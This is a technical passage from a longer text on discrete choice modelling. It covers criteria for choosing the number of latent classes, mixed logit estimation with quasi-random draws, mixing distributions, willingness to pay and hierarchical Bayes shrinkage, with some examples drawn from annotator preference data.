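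The datasets in the choice study were small. The smallest class could consist of five to ten households with about five purchases each, and no dataset had more than about 3,000 purchases. The result is good evidence for using AIC3 in a typical conjoint study or scanner panel, but it provides little evidence about how well AIC3 works on data from thousands of annotators.

Brochado and Martins simulated 7,776 regression datasets, each with two or three classes and 100 or 300 individuals, and found that the errors differed between criteria.

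| Criterion | Too few classes | Correct | Too many classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 11% | 63% | 26% |
| AIC3 | 23% | 71% | 6% |
| BIC | 40% | 58% | 2% |
| CAIC | 43% | 55% | 2% |
| ICL-BIC | 28% | 70% | 2% |

A penalty of 4 selected the correct number of classes 68% of the time. The Hannan-Quinn criterion, whose penalty was between 3.0 and 3.5 in these samples, did so 69% of the time. The best penalty for such data therefore seems to be around 3 or 4, and the exact value matters little.

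### Small classes

The penalty for adding a class is the same whether it contains 5% or 30% of the people, so a small class must improve the fit more per member. In the worked example, BIC requires the log-likelihood to improve by 22.8 points. If the class contains 5% of the 300 people and all the improvement comes from them, each of the 15 members must contribute 1.5 points on average. The new class must therefore make a typical member's whole series of choices 4.6 times as probable under BIC, or 2.2 times under AIC3. For a class with 90 members, 1.3 times is enough under BIC.

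In *Identifying Small Market Segments with Mixture Regression Models*, Oliveira-Brochado and Martins (2014) simulated datasets of 300 individuals with two large classes and one small class, which contained 5% to 10% of the individuals. They varied the distance between the small class's coefficients and those of the nearest large class. The table gives the percentages of datasets for which the chosen number of classes was too low, correct, or too high.

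| Criterion | Small class far away | Medium distance | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 2 / 58 / 40 | 3 / 52 / 45 | 18 / 34 / 48 |
| AIC3 | 18 / 78 / 4 | 37 / 59 / 4 | 33 / 34 / 33 |
| BIC | 18 / 77 / 5 | 34 / 61 / 5 | 74 / 18 / 8 |
| ICL-BIC | 13 / 77 / 10 | 26 / 61 / 13 | 87 / 10 / 3 |

Only the large differences in these results are trustworthy. BIC has a heavier penalty than AIC3, so it can never choose more classes on the same fits, yet at medium distance AIC3 chose too few classes slightly more often than BIC. BIC clearly did much worse when the small class was close to a large one, though no criterion found such a class reliably. AIC3 chose too few classes, the right number and too many about equally often.

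The simulations also show that the chi-square table would be misleading. When the data came from two well-separated classes of equal size, BIC always chose the right number, but AIC chose too many in 24% of datasets. An extra class added at least seven parameters, so the chi-square distribution implies that AIC would choose too many in only about 5% of datasets or fewer.

Recommendations on which criteria to use for small classes have varied. Oliveira-Brochado and Martins (2006), in *Examining the segment retention problem for the “Group Satellite” case*, recommended penalties of 3 and 4, and their 2014 paper added BIC, CAIC and ICL-BIC. Their later results support the longer list only for small classes that are fairly distinct. In Brochado and Martins' 2020 simulations, ICL-BIC did best when the smallest class held 5% to 10% of individuals, and was correct 64% of the time. This is surprising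 because ICL-BIC adds a further penalty to BIC. It can choose more classes than BIC only if the extra class makes memberships clearer, which can happen when people who did not fit clearly into either of two classes get their own class.

### Why the studies disagree

AIC3 was best, or tied for best, in nine of the eleven simulation experiments that Tuma and Decker list. The two exceptions, both on structural equation models, favoured BIC and a sample-size-adjusted BIC. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from differences in how much information the data contain about each class.

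A heavy penalty misses real classes when the classes are similar and the sample is small. With distinct classes and a large sample, real classes improve the fit by far more than any of these penalties, and the main risk is adding a class that isn't real. In the worked example, ten times as many people would raise BIC's required improvement only from 22.8 to 32.0 points, while a real class would improve the fit about ten times as much. Brame, Nagin and Wasserman (2006), in *Exploring Some Analytical Characteristics of Finite Mixture Models*, ran simulations for criminology and found that AIC did better than BIC in most three-group cases, but BIC did better when the groups were well separated and the samples large.

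Which criterion works best also depends on the true number of classes. In Brochado and Martins' simulations, the approximate weight of evidence, which has a very heavy penalty, was right 99% of the time when there were two classes, but AIC was among the best criteria when there were three. A study that simulates mostly two-class populations will therefore make criteria with heavy penalties look better than they are.

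Correlated attributes also make classes harder to detect. Becker and colleagues measured correlation with the variance inflation factor, which is how many times larger the variance of a coefficient's estimate becomes because its attribute overlaps with the others. The average success rate of the four best criteria, including AIC3, was 21 percentage points lower at a factor of 2.4 than at 1, and 47 points lower at 10.7. Nearly all the additional errors underestimated the number of classes.

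Finally, *Order selection in finite mixtures of linear regressions* (Depraetere and Vandebroek, 2014) points out that most simulations include the true model among the candidates. But real people in the same class do not have identical tastes. Suppose that splitting a class in two captures some of this variation and improves the fit by 0.01 points per person. With 300 people the total improvement is 3 points, which is too small for any criterion to accept the split. AIC accepts it at about 800 people, AIC3 at 1,200 and BIC at 3,300. The number of classes then depends on the sample size, and a continuous spread of tastes can appear as several classes.

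*Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (2020) studies Bayesian mixture models that put a prior on the number of components. It proves that if the assumed shape of the components is even slightly wrong, the posterior probability of any particular finite number of components goes to zero as the data grow. As samples get larger, it therefore makes more sense to ask how many classes are useful than to look for the one true number.

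### Held-out people and held-out choices

Testing a model on held-out data avoids the need for a penalty. Panel data can be held out in two ways, which measure different things.

The first is to set aside some people entirely. The researcher estimates the class shares and coefficients from everyone else, then computes the log-likelihood of the set $H$ of held-out people,

$$LL_{\text{people}} = \sum_{n \in H} \ln \sum_c \hat\pi_c K_n(\hat\beta_c),$$

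where $K_n$ is the probability of all of person $n$'s choices within a class. This measures how well the model describes new people from the same population.

Scoring each person's choices together is important. When half the annotators pick the longer answer 90% of the time and the other half pick it 10% of the time, scoring choices separately cannot distinguish a two-class model from a pooled one. When five choices per person are scored together, the average log-likelihood per person is −3.47 under the pooled model and −2.29 under the two-class model.

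The second way is to keep everyone in the estimation sample but set aside some of each person's choices. The remaining choices give membership probabilities $\hat h_{nc}$, which replace the class shares:

$$LL_{\text{choices}} = \sum_n \ln \sum_c \hat h_{nc} \prod_{t \in H_n} L_{nt}(\hat\beta_c),$$

where $H_n$ contains person $n$'s held-out choices. If an annotator picked the longer answer in four of five training comparisons, the two-class model gives it a 90% chance in the sixth. Broers used membership probabilities in this way to predict cracker purchases, and compared models by hit rate, meaning how often they predicted the right brand. The thesis concludes that neither hit rates nor BIC nor likelihood-ratio tests were enough on their own to select a model.

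Testing on held-out choices and testing on held-out people can favour different numbers of classes. Suppose three unusual people in a sample of 300 get a class of their own. The class may predict their held-out choices very well, because its coefficients were fitted to their other choices. It improves the score on held-out people only if the population contains more people like them. Holding out choices suits a shop that wants to predict its regular customers' next purchases, while holding out people suits a developer who wants to know which kinds of annotator exist or how future annotators will choose.

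Small classes also make a single split unreliable. If 60 of 300 people are held out, a class with 5% of the population has about three members among them. Cross-validation reduces this problem by dividing people into, say, ten groups and holding out each in turn, so that everyone is tested once. It requires ten times as much fitting, but it still works for neural reward models, where the number of parameters means little.

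### A procedure

1. Fit one class, then two, and continue until AIC has risen twice in a row. Use many random starts for each number.

2. Tabulate the log-likelihood, AIC, AIC3, BIC and the size of the smallest class, and state what $N$ counts. With more than 20 people, BIC never chooses more classes than AIC3, and AIC3 never more than AIC, so BIC and AIC mark the ends of a range. For samples of a few hundred people, AIC3 is a sensible starting point within it.

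3. Compare the models in that range by cross-validation, holding out people or choices according to the purpose. Compute the difference in log-likelihood between two models for each person, and use the variation of these differences to judge whether the average could be chance. Where criteria and cross-validation leave two neighbouring numbers in doubt, run the bootstrap test on that pair if the computing time allows.

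4. Check stability by refitting the models to random halves of the people. A class should reappear in both halves with a similar share and similar coefficients. Two thirds of the 108 segmentation studies in Tuma and Decker's survey did not examine stability at all. A class of 15 people will often fail this check because each half contains only seven or eight of them, so failure is a reason to collect more data before ruling the class out.

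5. Read the coefficients. An extra class may reveal a new taste, such as a dislike of long answers, or only divide an existing class into people with stronger and weaker versions of the same taste. Sawtooth Software's *Selecting the Number of Segments in Latent Class MNL* suggests looking for the point where the criteria stop improving quickly, and then examining the next one or two solutions as well. It adds that most clients cannot work with more than about six segments. That limit is a good reason to simplify a marketing plan, but a model built only for prediction does not have to respect it.

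6. If two numbers remain plausible, calculate the quantity of interest under both, such as the predicted effect of a price change or the share of annotators who prefer shorter answers. If the results are similar, choose the smaller model, since Andrews and Currim found that too many classes bias the coefficients more than too few. If they differ, report both.

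## Fitting a mixed logit by simulation

With a continuous mixing distribution, the researcher no longer has to choose a number of classes, but has to choose the shape of the distribution and approximate an integral. Let $f(\beta \mid \theta)$ be the density of tastes, with parameters $\theta$ such as means and variances. The probability of person $n$'s whole sequence of choices is

$$P_n(\theta) = \int K_n(\beta)\, f(\beta \mid \theta)\, d\beta,$$

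where $K_n(\beta)$ is, as before, the product of the logit probabilities of the options the person chose.

In a latent class model, this integral is a short sum. With normally distributed tastes it has no closed form, even for a single choice between two options with one attribute, where the integrand is a logistic curve multiplied by a bell curve. Quadrature approximates a one-dimensional integral like this from the integrand's values at a few well-chosen points. But at ten points per coefficient, five varying coefficients require 100,000 evaluations per person, and ten coefficients require 10 billion. Ying (2019) finds that one version, Gauss-Hermite quadrature, is a powerful alternative to simulation with up to about six random coefficients. For larger models, researchers average over random draws, because the number of draws needed does not multiply with each added coefficient.

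### Simulated likelihood step by step

Suppose each coefficient $k$ has an independent normal distribution with mean $b_k$ and standard deviation $s_k$.

1. For each person, draw $R$ sets of standard normal numbers $\zeta$ and store them.
2. Convert them into coefficients at the current parameter values, $\beta_k = b_k + s_k\zeta_k$.
3. For each draw, compute $K_n(\beta)$, the probability of all the person's choices.
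4. Average these $R$ probabilities to get the simulated probability $\hat P_n$.
5. Take the logarithm of $\hat P_n$ and add up over people.
6. Adjust the means and standard deviations to raise this total, and return to step 2 until no adjustment helps.

The program reuses the stored draws on every pass. If it made new draws each time, the total would change even when the parameters did not, so a higher total might come from the new draws rather than from better parameters.

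Suppose an annotator picks the longer answer in all three comparisons, and it is one unit longer each time. The length coefficient currently has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Four draws give the following results.

| Stored number $\zeta$ | Length coefficient | Probability of one such choice | Probability of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | −1.30 | 0.214 | 0.010 |
| −0.3 | 0.05 | 0.512 | 0.135 |
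| 0.4 | 1.10 | 0.750 | 0.422 |
| 1.1 | 2.15 | 0.896 | 0.719 |

The last column averages 0.321, so this annotator contributes ln 0.321, or −1.14, to the simulated log-likelihood. Raising the mean coefficient to 1.0 with the same stored numbers would increase the average to 0.419.

The program must use each draw for all of a person's choices. Averaging the one-choice probabilities before multiplying them would give 0.593 for each comparison and 0.593³ = 0.209 for all three. That would be right for three different annotators who each chose once, but it is too low for a single annotator, whose choices are correlated.

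### The bias from taking logarithms

The average $\hat P_n$ is correct on average, but its logarithm is too low on average. If simulation returns 0.1 half the time and 0.3 the other half, the mean is 0.2, whose logarithm is −1.61, but the two logarithms average −1.75. To find the size of the bias, write $\hat P_n = P_n + e$ and expand the logarithm to second order:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ln \hat P_n] \approx \ln P_n - \frac{\mathbb{E}[e^2]}{2P_n^2} = \ln P_n - \frac{s_n^2}{2RP_n^2}.$$

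Here $s_n$ is the standard deviation of $K_n(\beta)$ across draws, and the last step assumes independent draws. For a person with $P_n = 0.2$ and $s_n = 0.2$, the bias is about −0.05 with 10 draws and −0.005 with 100. In a sample of 1,000 such people, the bias lowers the log-likelihood by about 50 points with 10 draws and 5 points with 100.

The bias affects the estimates only because it differs across parameter values. $s_n/P_n$ usually grows with the spread of tastes, so using too few draws tends to favour parameter values under which people differ less. Collecting data from more people does not help, because each person adds to the bias. The number of draws per person has to grow faster than the square root of the number of people for the bias to become negligible as the sample grows.

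Bastin and Cirillo (2010), in *Reducing simulation bias in mixed logit model estimation*, simulated choices among five options by 1,000 to 4,000 people, using five normally distributed coefficients, each with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. They measured the combined bias of the coefficients against estimates from 10,000 draws, which they treated as the truth. When each person chose once, the bias was lowest (0.018) with 2,000 people and 2,000 draws, and highest (0.297) with 4,000 people and 500 draws. With 1,000 people and 500 draws, it was 0.094. The formula does not predict that quadrupling the sample would triple the bias, but each figure comes from only ten runs, so part of that increase may be chance.

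They correct for this by estimating the bias term from the same draws and adding it back to the log-likelihood, which takes almost no extra computation. This removed 50% to 90% of the bias when each person made one choice, but mostly only 15% to 60% when each made ten, and in one case it made the bias about 10% worse. Bastin and Cirillo point out that the search also partly fits the particular draws, which makes the maximised log-likelihood too high. The correction does not remove this opposing error.

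### Halton and other quasi-random draws

Seven independent draws can easily all fall on the same side of the mean. Quasi-random draws avoid this by spreading the points evenly. A Halton sequence divides the interval from 0 to 1 into equal parts, using a prime number, and then keeps subdividing the parts. With the prime 2 it runs

$$\tfrac12,\ \tfrac14,\ \tfrac34,\ \tfrac18,\ \tfrac58,\ \tfrac38,\ \tfrac78,\ \dots$$

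and with the prime 3 it runs 1/3, 2/3, 1/9, 4/9, 7/9 and so on. The inverse of the normal distribution function turns these into normal draws: 1/2 becomes 0, and 1/4 and 3/4 become −0.67 and 0.67. Each random coefficient gets its own prime, and each person gets the next stretch of the sequence.

In *Halton Sequences for Mixed Logit*, Train (2000) found less simulation noise with 100 Halton draws than with 1,000 random ones. This confirmed an earlier result by Chandra Bhat, but Train warned that the finding needed further investigation. When many coefficients vary, the Halton draws for different coefficients can be correlated. For example, the ninth and tenth coefficients use the primes 23 and 29, whose sequences start 1/23, 2/23, 3/23 and 1/29, 2/29, 3/29. The two coefficients therefore rise together for the first 22 draws, as if everyone with a high value of one had a high value of the other.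 Researchers shuffle or scramble the sequences to avoid this. *Scrambled Halton Sequences* reports that scrambling improves on the standard version in models with many random coefficients.

*Quasi-Random Simulation of Discrete Choice Models* (Sándor and Train, 2004) compares independent draws, two types of Halton draws and four types of nets. Nets are sets of draws with a fixed number of points in every cell of certain grids. All the quasi-random methods did far better than independent draws, and two of the nets did better than both types of Halton draws.

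In *Simulation error in maximum likelihood estimation of discrete choice models*, Czajkowski and Budziński (2018) ran a larger comparison and found that Sobol draws, another evenly spread sequence, consistently had the smallest error. Matching the precision of Sobol draws in the coefficients took about 1.5 times as many Halton draws or 4.6 times as many pseudo-random draws. Czajkowski and Budziński also object that the result about 100 Halton draws led some researchers to use very few draws, which can be too few for accurate estimates even with a sequence that does much better than random numbers.

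The number of draws needed depends on what the researcher wants to know. One extra parameter passes a likelihood ratio test at the 5% level if it raises the log-likelihood by 1.92. Czajkowski and Budziński estimate that, with 400 people making four choices each, 173 draws are enough to be 95% sure that a change of draws alone would not produce such a difference. With 1,200 people making twelve choices each, it takes 2,095 draws. Getting the coefficients to within 5% takes fewer draws for the large sample (575) than for the small one (1,230). The pattern reverses because errors in the log-likelihood add up over people, while noise in the coefficients partly averages out. Czajkowski and Budziński recommend at least 1,000 draws, which took 0.2 seconds per iteration on the smaller dataset.

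### Checking that the estimates are stable

The simplest way to check that there are enough draws is to refit the model with different draws, and then with twice as many, until the log-likelihood, coefficients and standard errors stop changing by amounts that matter. In *A new empirical approach for mitigating exploding implicit prices*, Crastes dit Sourd (2023) used 2,500 Sobol draws, re-estimated a series of models with 5,000 and 10,000, and found no substantial differences. *Some Practical Issues in Maximum Simulated Likelihood* (1997) constructs a formal test of whether the number of draws is adequate.

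Standard errors need as much attention as coefficients, because too few draws can hide that the data do not identify the model. Chiou and Walker, in *Masking Identification of Discrete Choice Models under Simulation Methods*, give the example of households choosing among five telephone services, three with a flat fee and two with charges for usage. They added a normally distributed taste for each of the two groups of services. Choices between the groups depend only on the difference between these tastes, so the data can identify the sum of their variances but not each variance separately.

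With 1,000 Halton draws, the program still returned separate estimates with ordinary standard errors. The problem became visible only at 2,000 Halton draws, when the program could no longer compute standard errors. Pseudo-random draws were more misleading. With 2,000 of them, taste appeared to vary for flat-fee services but not for usage-based ones, and with 5,000 the result was reversed.

Chiou and Walker explain this using the case of a single draw per person. The utility $(b + s\zeta_n)x$ then equals $bx + s(\zeta_n x)$, so the model is a plain logit with an extra, meaningless variable $\zeta_n x$. With a few draws, the simulated likelihood can still have a single peak, as a plain logit's does, and the peak flattens only as the number of draws rises.

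### From logit to mixed logit in one dataset

The guide to the R program *mlogit* on R-Forge uses data on Dutch travellers who repeatedly chose between two hypothetical train trips that differed in price, travel time, number of changes and comfort. It fits a plain logit and then a mixed logit in which the price coefficient is the same for everyone and the other three vary across travellers, following correlated normal distributions. The signs are reversed, so a positive coefficient means people dislike the attribute.

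| | Logit | Mixed logit |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.067 | 0.147 |
| Hour of travel, mean | 1.72 | 4.89 |
| Hour of travel, standard deviation | – | 5.35 |
| Mean value of an hour | 25.5 | 33.4 |

Both coefficients more than double, mainly because the logit fixes the variance of the random error and measures coefficients relative to it. In the plain logit, that error includes each person's departure from average tastes. The mixed logit captures those departures by letting the coefficients vary from person to person. The remaining error is smaller, so the coefficients become larger.

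This common change in units cancels out in ratios of coefficients. The time coefficient rises by a factor of 2.8 and the price coefficient by a factor of 2.2, so the mean value of an hour rises by 31%. The guide's euro values for an hour are probably almost five times too high, because its code converts guilders to euros by multiplying prices by 2.20371, the number of guilders in a euro, instead of dividing by it. With that correction, an hour is worth about €5.30 in the logit and €6.90 in the mixed logit.

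The mixed logit fits far better, with a likelihood ratio statistic of 388 for six extra parameters. However, the guide used only 100 Halton draws. Its three tests of whether the coefficients are correlated all reject independence at the 5% level, but the wide gap between their statistics (10, 43 and 103) is a good reason to refit the model with more draws.

*Week 10*, a set of lecture slides by Woerman, shows a similar rise in the magnitude of the coefficients for 250 Californian households choosing heating and cooling systems. The coefficient on installation cost goes from −0.23 to −0.57, and the one on operating cost from −1.94 to −3.97. But each household chose only once, and neither standard deviation differs significantly from zero on its own. The standard error of the installation coefficient grows from 0.04 to 0.26.

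### Choosing the distribution

The data alone rarely determine the shape of the mixing distribution, and Hess and colleagues warn that choosing an inappropriate shape carries a major risk of misleading results.

A normal distribution always implies that some people have a positive coefficient and others a negative one. In the Dutch data, a mean of 4.89 and a standard deviation of 5.35 imply that 18% of travellers prefer a slower train. Some travellers may, but the normal curve is symmetric, so if it is wide enough to fit a group with a very strong dislike of travel time, it also includes people who prefer longer journeys. The normal is a more natural choice for an annotator's taste for length, since annotators could plausibly prefer either longer or shorter responses.

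A lognormal coefficient is the exponential of a normal one, $\beta = \exp(m + s\zeta)$, so it is always positive. For price, whose coefficient should be negative, the researcher first reverses the sign of the attribute. The lognormal distribution has a long right tail. Its mean is $e^{s^2/2}$ times its median, which is a factor of 1.6 when $s = 1$ and 7.4 when $s = 2$, so a few people with extreme tastes can dominate the average.

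Bounded distributions have no tail. The *mlogit* program offers one, a triangular distribution that runs from zero to twice its mean. It has one parameter, so its standard deviation is always 41% of its mean. In the guide's second example, travellers choose how to get from Freetown's airport to the city, and every option carries a risk of death. Using this distribution for the cost and risk coefficients raised the log-likelihood by 37 points without adding a parameter. The cost coefficient nearly doubled while the risk coefficient rose by about a tenth, so the implied value of a statistical life, measured by the ratio of the mean coefficients, fell from about $980,000 to roughly $540,000.

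Coefficients can also vary together. The Choice Modelling Academy (2025) notes in its course slides that most applications treat them as independent, although people who care more about time may care less about cost. To simulate correlated normals, the program computes $\beta = b + L\zeta$, where $L$ is a lower-triangular matrix and $LL^\top$ is the covariance matrix. With $K$ random coefficients this matrix has $K(K+1)/2$ free elements:

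| Random coefficients | Variances | Covariances | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 499,500 | 500,500 |

Adding three covariances to the Dutch model raised its log-likelihood by 21 points. The estimated correlation between the coefficients on time and comfort was 0.37, but this could partly reflect differences in how consistently people choose, since more consistent people have larger coefficients on everything. A full covariance matrix is impractical to estimate for a reward model with thousands of features.

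More flexible shapes need only a few extra parameters. Crastes dit Sourd uses a polynomial suggested by Fosgerau and Mabit, $\beta = m + s_1\zeta + s_2\zeta^2$, which becomes lopsided when $s_2$ is not zero and has mean $m + s_2$. Train's logit-mixed logit goes further. It puts the share of people at each point $\beta_r$ of a grid equal to

$$\pi_r = \frac{\exp(\alpha^\top z(\beta_r))}{\sum_{r'} \exp(\alpha^\top z(\beta_{r'}))},$$

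where the researcher chooses the functions in $z$ and estimates $\alpha$. With one random coefficient and $z = (\beta, \beta^2)$, the result can be a normal curve cut off at the ends of the grid. Adding $\beta^3$ and $\beta^4$ allows two peaks, and step functions give a histogram. The exponential keeps every share positive and the denominator makes them add up to one.

### Willingness to pay

Willingness to pay for an attribute is its coefficient divided by the negative of the price coefficient. When both coefficients vary across people, the mean of this ratio may not exist. For example, if the size of the price coefficient is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the mean of its inverse is $\int_0^1 dc/c$, which is infinite because people with almost no sensitivity to price would pay very large amounts.

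Daly, Hess and Train (2012), in *Assuring finite moments for willingness to pay in random coefficients models*, prove a general criterion for willingness to pay to have a finite mean and variance. Let $c$ be the size of the price coefficient, with density $f(c)$. If $c$ is independent of the attribute's coefficient, the mean is finite when, as $c$ approaches zero, $f(c)$ falls to zero at least as fast as some positive power of $c$. The variance is finite when that power is greater than one.

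| Distribution of the price coefficient | Mean exists | Variance exists |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, or normal cut off at zero | No | No |
| Uniform starting at zero | No | No |
| Triangular starting at zero | Yes | No |
| Lognormal | Yes | Yes |
| Any distribution bounded away from zero | Yes | Yes |

Simulation hides the problem because an average of finitely many ratios is always finite, even when the distribution has no finite mean. Daly and colleagues simulated the value of an hour ten times, with ten million draws each time. With a uniform price coefficient, the simulated mean averaged £60 across runs, with a standard deviation of £14. With a normal coefficient, it averaged £1.90, with a standard deviation of £6.60. Discarding the most extreme 1% of draws gave a stable mean of £7.24, but the results then depend on how much the researcher discards. Raising the share to 10% barely changed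 the mean but cut the variance from 1,955 to 171.

Percentiles always exist, and the median in the normal case was steady at £5.60. Percentiles also suit annotators, for whom length might take the place of price. The ratio would then be the number of extra words someone would accept for a given gain in accuracy. Because some people like long answers and others don't, the mean of that ratio may not exist, but the share of people who would prefer a particular longer and more accurate answer always does.

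The difficulty affects even a plain logit. The estimated price coefficient has a sampling error, and if that error is normal, the estimate can fall near zero. Carson (2019) shows that the standard error of willingness to pay is then undefined, and proposes writing the size of the price coefficient as an exponential and estimating the exponent, which rules out zero and the wrong sign.

In a mixed logit, a lognormal price coefficient guarantees that mean willingness to pay is finite, but the estimate may still be implausible. Crastes dit Sourd fitted models to four surveys, about coffee, chicken, forests and flood protection. The model with correlated coefficients and a lognormal price coefficient had the best BIC in all four. But it gave a much higher mean willingness to pay than a model estimated directly in money terms, in one case 1,311% higher.

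Estimating in money terms means rewriting utility as

$$U_{nj} = c_n\left(w_n^\top x_{nj} - \text{price}_{nj}\right) + \varepsilon_{nj},$$

where $c_n$ is person $n$'s sensitivity to price and $w_n$ contains the amounts the person would pay for each attribute. The researcher gives $c_n$ and $w_n$ distributions and simulates as before. If $w_n$ is normal, its mean is a parameter of the model and is always finite. Train and Weeks developed this approach in *Discrete Choice Models in Preference Space and Willingness-to Pay Space*. They note that the two ways of writing the model are equivalent in general but not with convenient distributions. A normal $w_n$ and a lognormal $c_n$ make the attribute's ordinary coefficient a product of the two, which is neither normal nor lognormal.

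Models in money terms often fit somewhat worse, and they help prevent very large values only for amounts expressed in the chosen kind of money. A car survey had two kinds, purchase price and running costs. Crastes dit Sourd expressed values in one and derived them for the other from a lognormal coefficient, and the derived values were far larger.

Crastes dit Sourd proposes keeping the ordinary form and shifting the lognormal away from zero, with a price coefficient of $-e^m - e^{m + s\zeta}$. This fitted almost as well as the plain lognormal in all four surveys, and mean willingness to pay was on average 7% above that of the model in money terms. But the formula assumes that everyone is at least half as sensitive to price as the median person. When Crastes dit Sourd estimated the shift from the data instead, it went the other way in all four surveys, so that some people appeared to prefer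 higher prices. Some respondents may have ignored the price, and a distribution that excludes them makes the average more believable without explaining their choices.

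## Estimating each person's tastes with hierarchical Bayes

A fitted mixed logit describes how tastes vary across a population, but many users want to know about particular people. Train (2003), in *Individual-Level Parameters*, gives an example of anglers choosing fishing sites. The coefficient on a campground at the site has an estimated mean of 0.116 and a standard deviation of 1.655, so 53% of anglers like campgrounds and 47% dislike them. Anyone recommending a site to one angler has to work out where that angler lies in this distribution. Hierarchical Bayes estimates each person's coefficients together with the distribution they come from.

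### Three levels

The model has three levels:

1. Given person $n$'s coefficients $\beta_n$, the person's choices follow a logit. As before, $K_n(\beta_n)$ is the probability of all of them.
2. The coefficients vary over people with a normal distribution, $\beta_n \sim N(b, W)$, with mean $b$ and covariance matrix $W$.
3. The researcher does not know $b$ and $W$ either, so they have priors of their own. The usual choices are a very wide normal for $b$ and an inverse-Wishart distribution for $W$. The inverse-Wishart is a distribution over covariance matrices, with a number of degrees of freedom $\nu$ and a scale matrix $S$.

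The first two levels are the mixed logit of the previous section. By Bayes' theorem, the joint posterior density of all the unknowns is proportional to

$$p(b, W)\prod_n K_n(\beta_n)\,\phi(\beta_n \mid b, W),$$

where $\phi$ is the normal density. With 300 people and six coefficients, this is a distribution over 1,827 numbers: 1,800 individual coefficients, six means and 21 variances and covariances. Nobody can work with it directly, so researchers draw from it.

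### One cycle of the sampler

The sampler starts from arbitrary values and updates one block of unknowns at a time, holding the others at their latest values. *Bayesian Estimation of Mixed Logit Models* (Akinc and Vandebroek, 2017) gives the formulas for each step.

**Each person's coefficients.** No standard distribution describes $\beta_n$ given everything else, so this step uses the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm. The program proposes new coefficients $\tilde\beta_n$ by adding a random normal step to the current ones, and computes the ratio

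$$F = \frac{K_n(\tilde\beta_n)\,\phi(\tilde\beta_n \mid b, W)}{K_n(\beta_n)\,\phi(\beta_n \mid b, W)}.$$

If $F$ is at least 1, the program accepts the proposal. Otherwise, the program accepts it with probability $F$ and keeps the old coefficients if it is rejected.

Suppose an annotator picked the longer answer in four of five comparisons, and the longer answer was one unit longer each time. The length coefficient currently has a population mean of 1.0 and a variance of 0.5, and this annotator's value is 0.5. A proposal of 1.2 makes the choices 1.42 times as probable and has 1.23 times the population density, so $F = 1.76$ and the program accepts it. If the next proposal is 2.4, the choices are 0.73 times as probable as at 1.2 and the density is 0.15 times as high, so the program accepts it with probability 11%.

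Once everyone's coefficients $\beta_n$ are given, the choices contain no further information about the population mean $b$. The program draws $b$ from a normal distribution centred on the average of the $\beta_n$, with covariance $W/N$. For 300 people and a coefficient variance of 0.5, the standard deviation of this draw is 0.04.

**The covariance matrix.** The program draws $W$ from an inverse-Wishart distribution with $\nu + N$ degrees of freedom and scale matrix

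$$S + \sum_n (\beta_n - b)(\beta_n - b)^\top.$$

The prior therefore has about the same effect as $\nu$ extra people whose squared deviations from the mean add up to $S$.

The cycle then begins again. The program never computes the integral over tastes that simulated likelihood must approximate. Train (2010), in *Bayesian Procedures*, credits Albert and Chib (1993) and McCulloch and Rossi (1994) with this advance for models with normal errors, and Allenby and Lenk (1994) and Allenby (1997) with applying it to the mixed logit.

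### Checking convergence

The early draws depend on the starting values, so researchers discard them as burn-in. If the sampler has converged, the later draws come from the posterior, and the average of one person's draws estimates that person's posterior mean.

Bierlaire (2025), in *Bayesian Estimation for Discrete Choice Models*, describes the standard check, which is to run several chains from widely separated starting points and see whether they end up with the same distribution. The statistic $\hat R$ compares the variation between chains with the variation within them and should be close to 1.0. Successive draws are also correlated, so $M$ draws carry less information than $M$ independent ones. The effective sample size is

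$$\text{ESS} = \frac{M}{1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\rho_k},$$

where $\rho_k$ is the correlation between draws $k$ cycles apart. If $\rho_k = 0.9^k$, 10,000 draws are worth 526 independent ones.

Rossi and Allenby (2003), in *Bayesian Statistics and Marketing*, warn that a researcher may stop a chain that moves too slowly and wrongly conclude that the posterior is very narrow. A high acceptance rate does not show that the chain is moving fast enough, since the program accepts nearly all proposals when the steps are tiny. Rossi and Allenby recommend trying the sampler on simulated data first, where the researcher knows the right answer.

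Newer software often replaces the random steps with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the slope of the log posterior to move all the unknowns a long way at once. Bierlaire's program Biogeme uses a version that sets the length of each move automatically. It handles large numbers of correlated parameters well, but isn't always faster. Akinc and Vandebroek cite a 2015 study by Ben-Akiva, McFadden and Train in which the older sampler took less computing time. Variational Bayes avoids sampling by fitting a simpler distribution to the posterior. *Variational Bayesian Inference for Mixed Logit Models* (2019) cites four studies that found it much faster, with practically no loss of predictive accuracy.

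### Shrinkage

A normal approximation shows what the method does to one person's estimate. Suppose a person's own choices, analysed alone, give a coefficient of $\hat\beta_n = 3.0$ with variance $s^2 = 1.5$. In the population, the coefficient has mean $b = 1.0$ and variance $v = 0.5$. The posterior mean is a weighted average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\beta_n \mid \text{choices}] = \lambda\hat\beta_n + (1-\lambda)\,b, \qquad \lambda = \frac{v}{v + s^2}.$$

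Here $\lambda = 0.5/2.0 = 0.25$, so the posterior mean is 0.25 × 3.0 + 0.75 × 1.0 = 1.5. An estimate as high as 3.0 is more likely to come from a person with fairly ordinary tastes who made some choices by chance than from someone whose taste is nearly three standard deviations above the mean.

The more choices a person makes, the more weight their own estimate gets. Suppose the variance of 1.5 came from eight choices and is inversely proportional to the number of choices, while the estimate stays at 3.0.

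| Choices | Variance of own estimate | Weight on own estimate | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0% | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 6.00 | 8% | 1.15 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 1.50 | 25% | 1.50 | 0.61 |
| 24 | 0.50 | 50% | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 72 | 0.17 | 75% | 2.50 | 0.35 |

An annotator with only two comparisons would therefore get nearly the same estimate as one with none. The weight also depends on how much people differ. If the population variance were 1.5 instead of 0.5, eight choices would get a weight of 50%.

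The normal approximation fails for someone who picks the longer answer every time, because the estimate from that person's choices alone is infinite. The hierarchical model still gives a finite estimate. After five such choices between answers one unit apart in length, the posterior density peaks at about 1.47.

### Why marketing adopted the method

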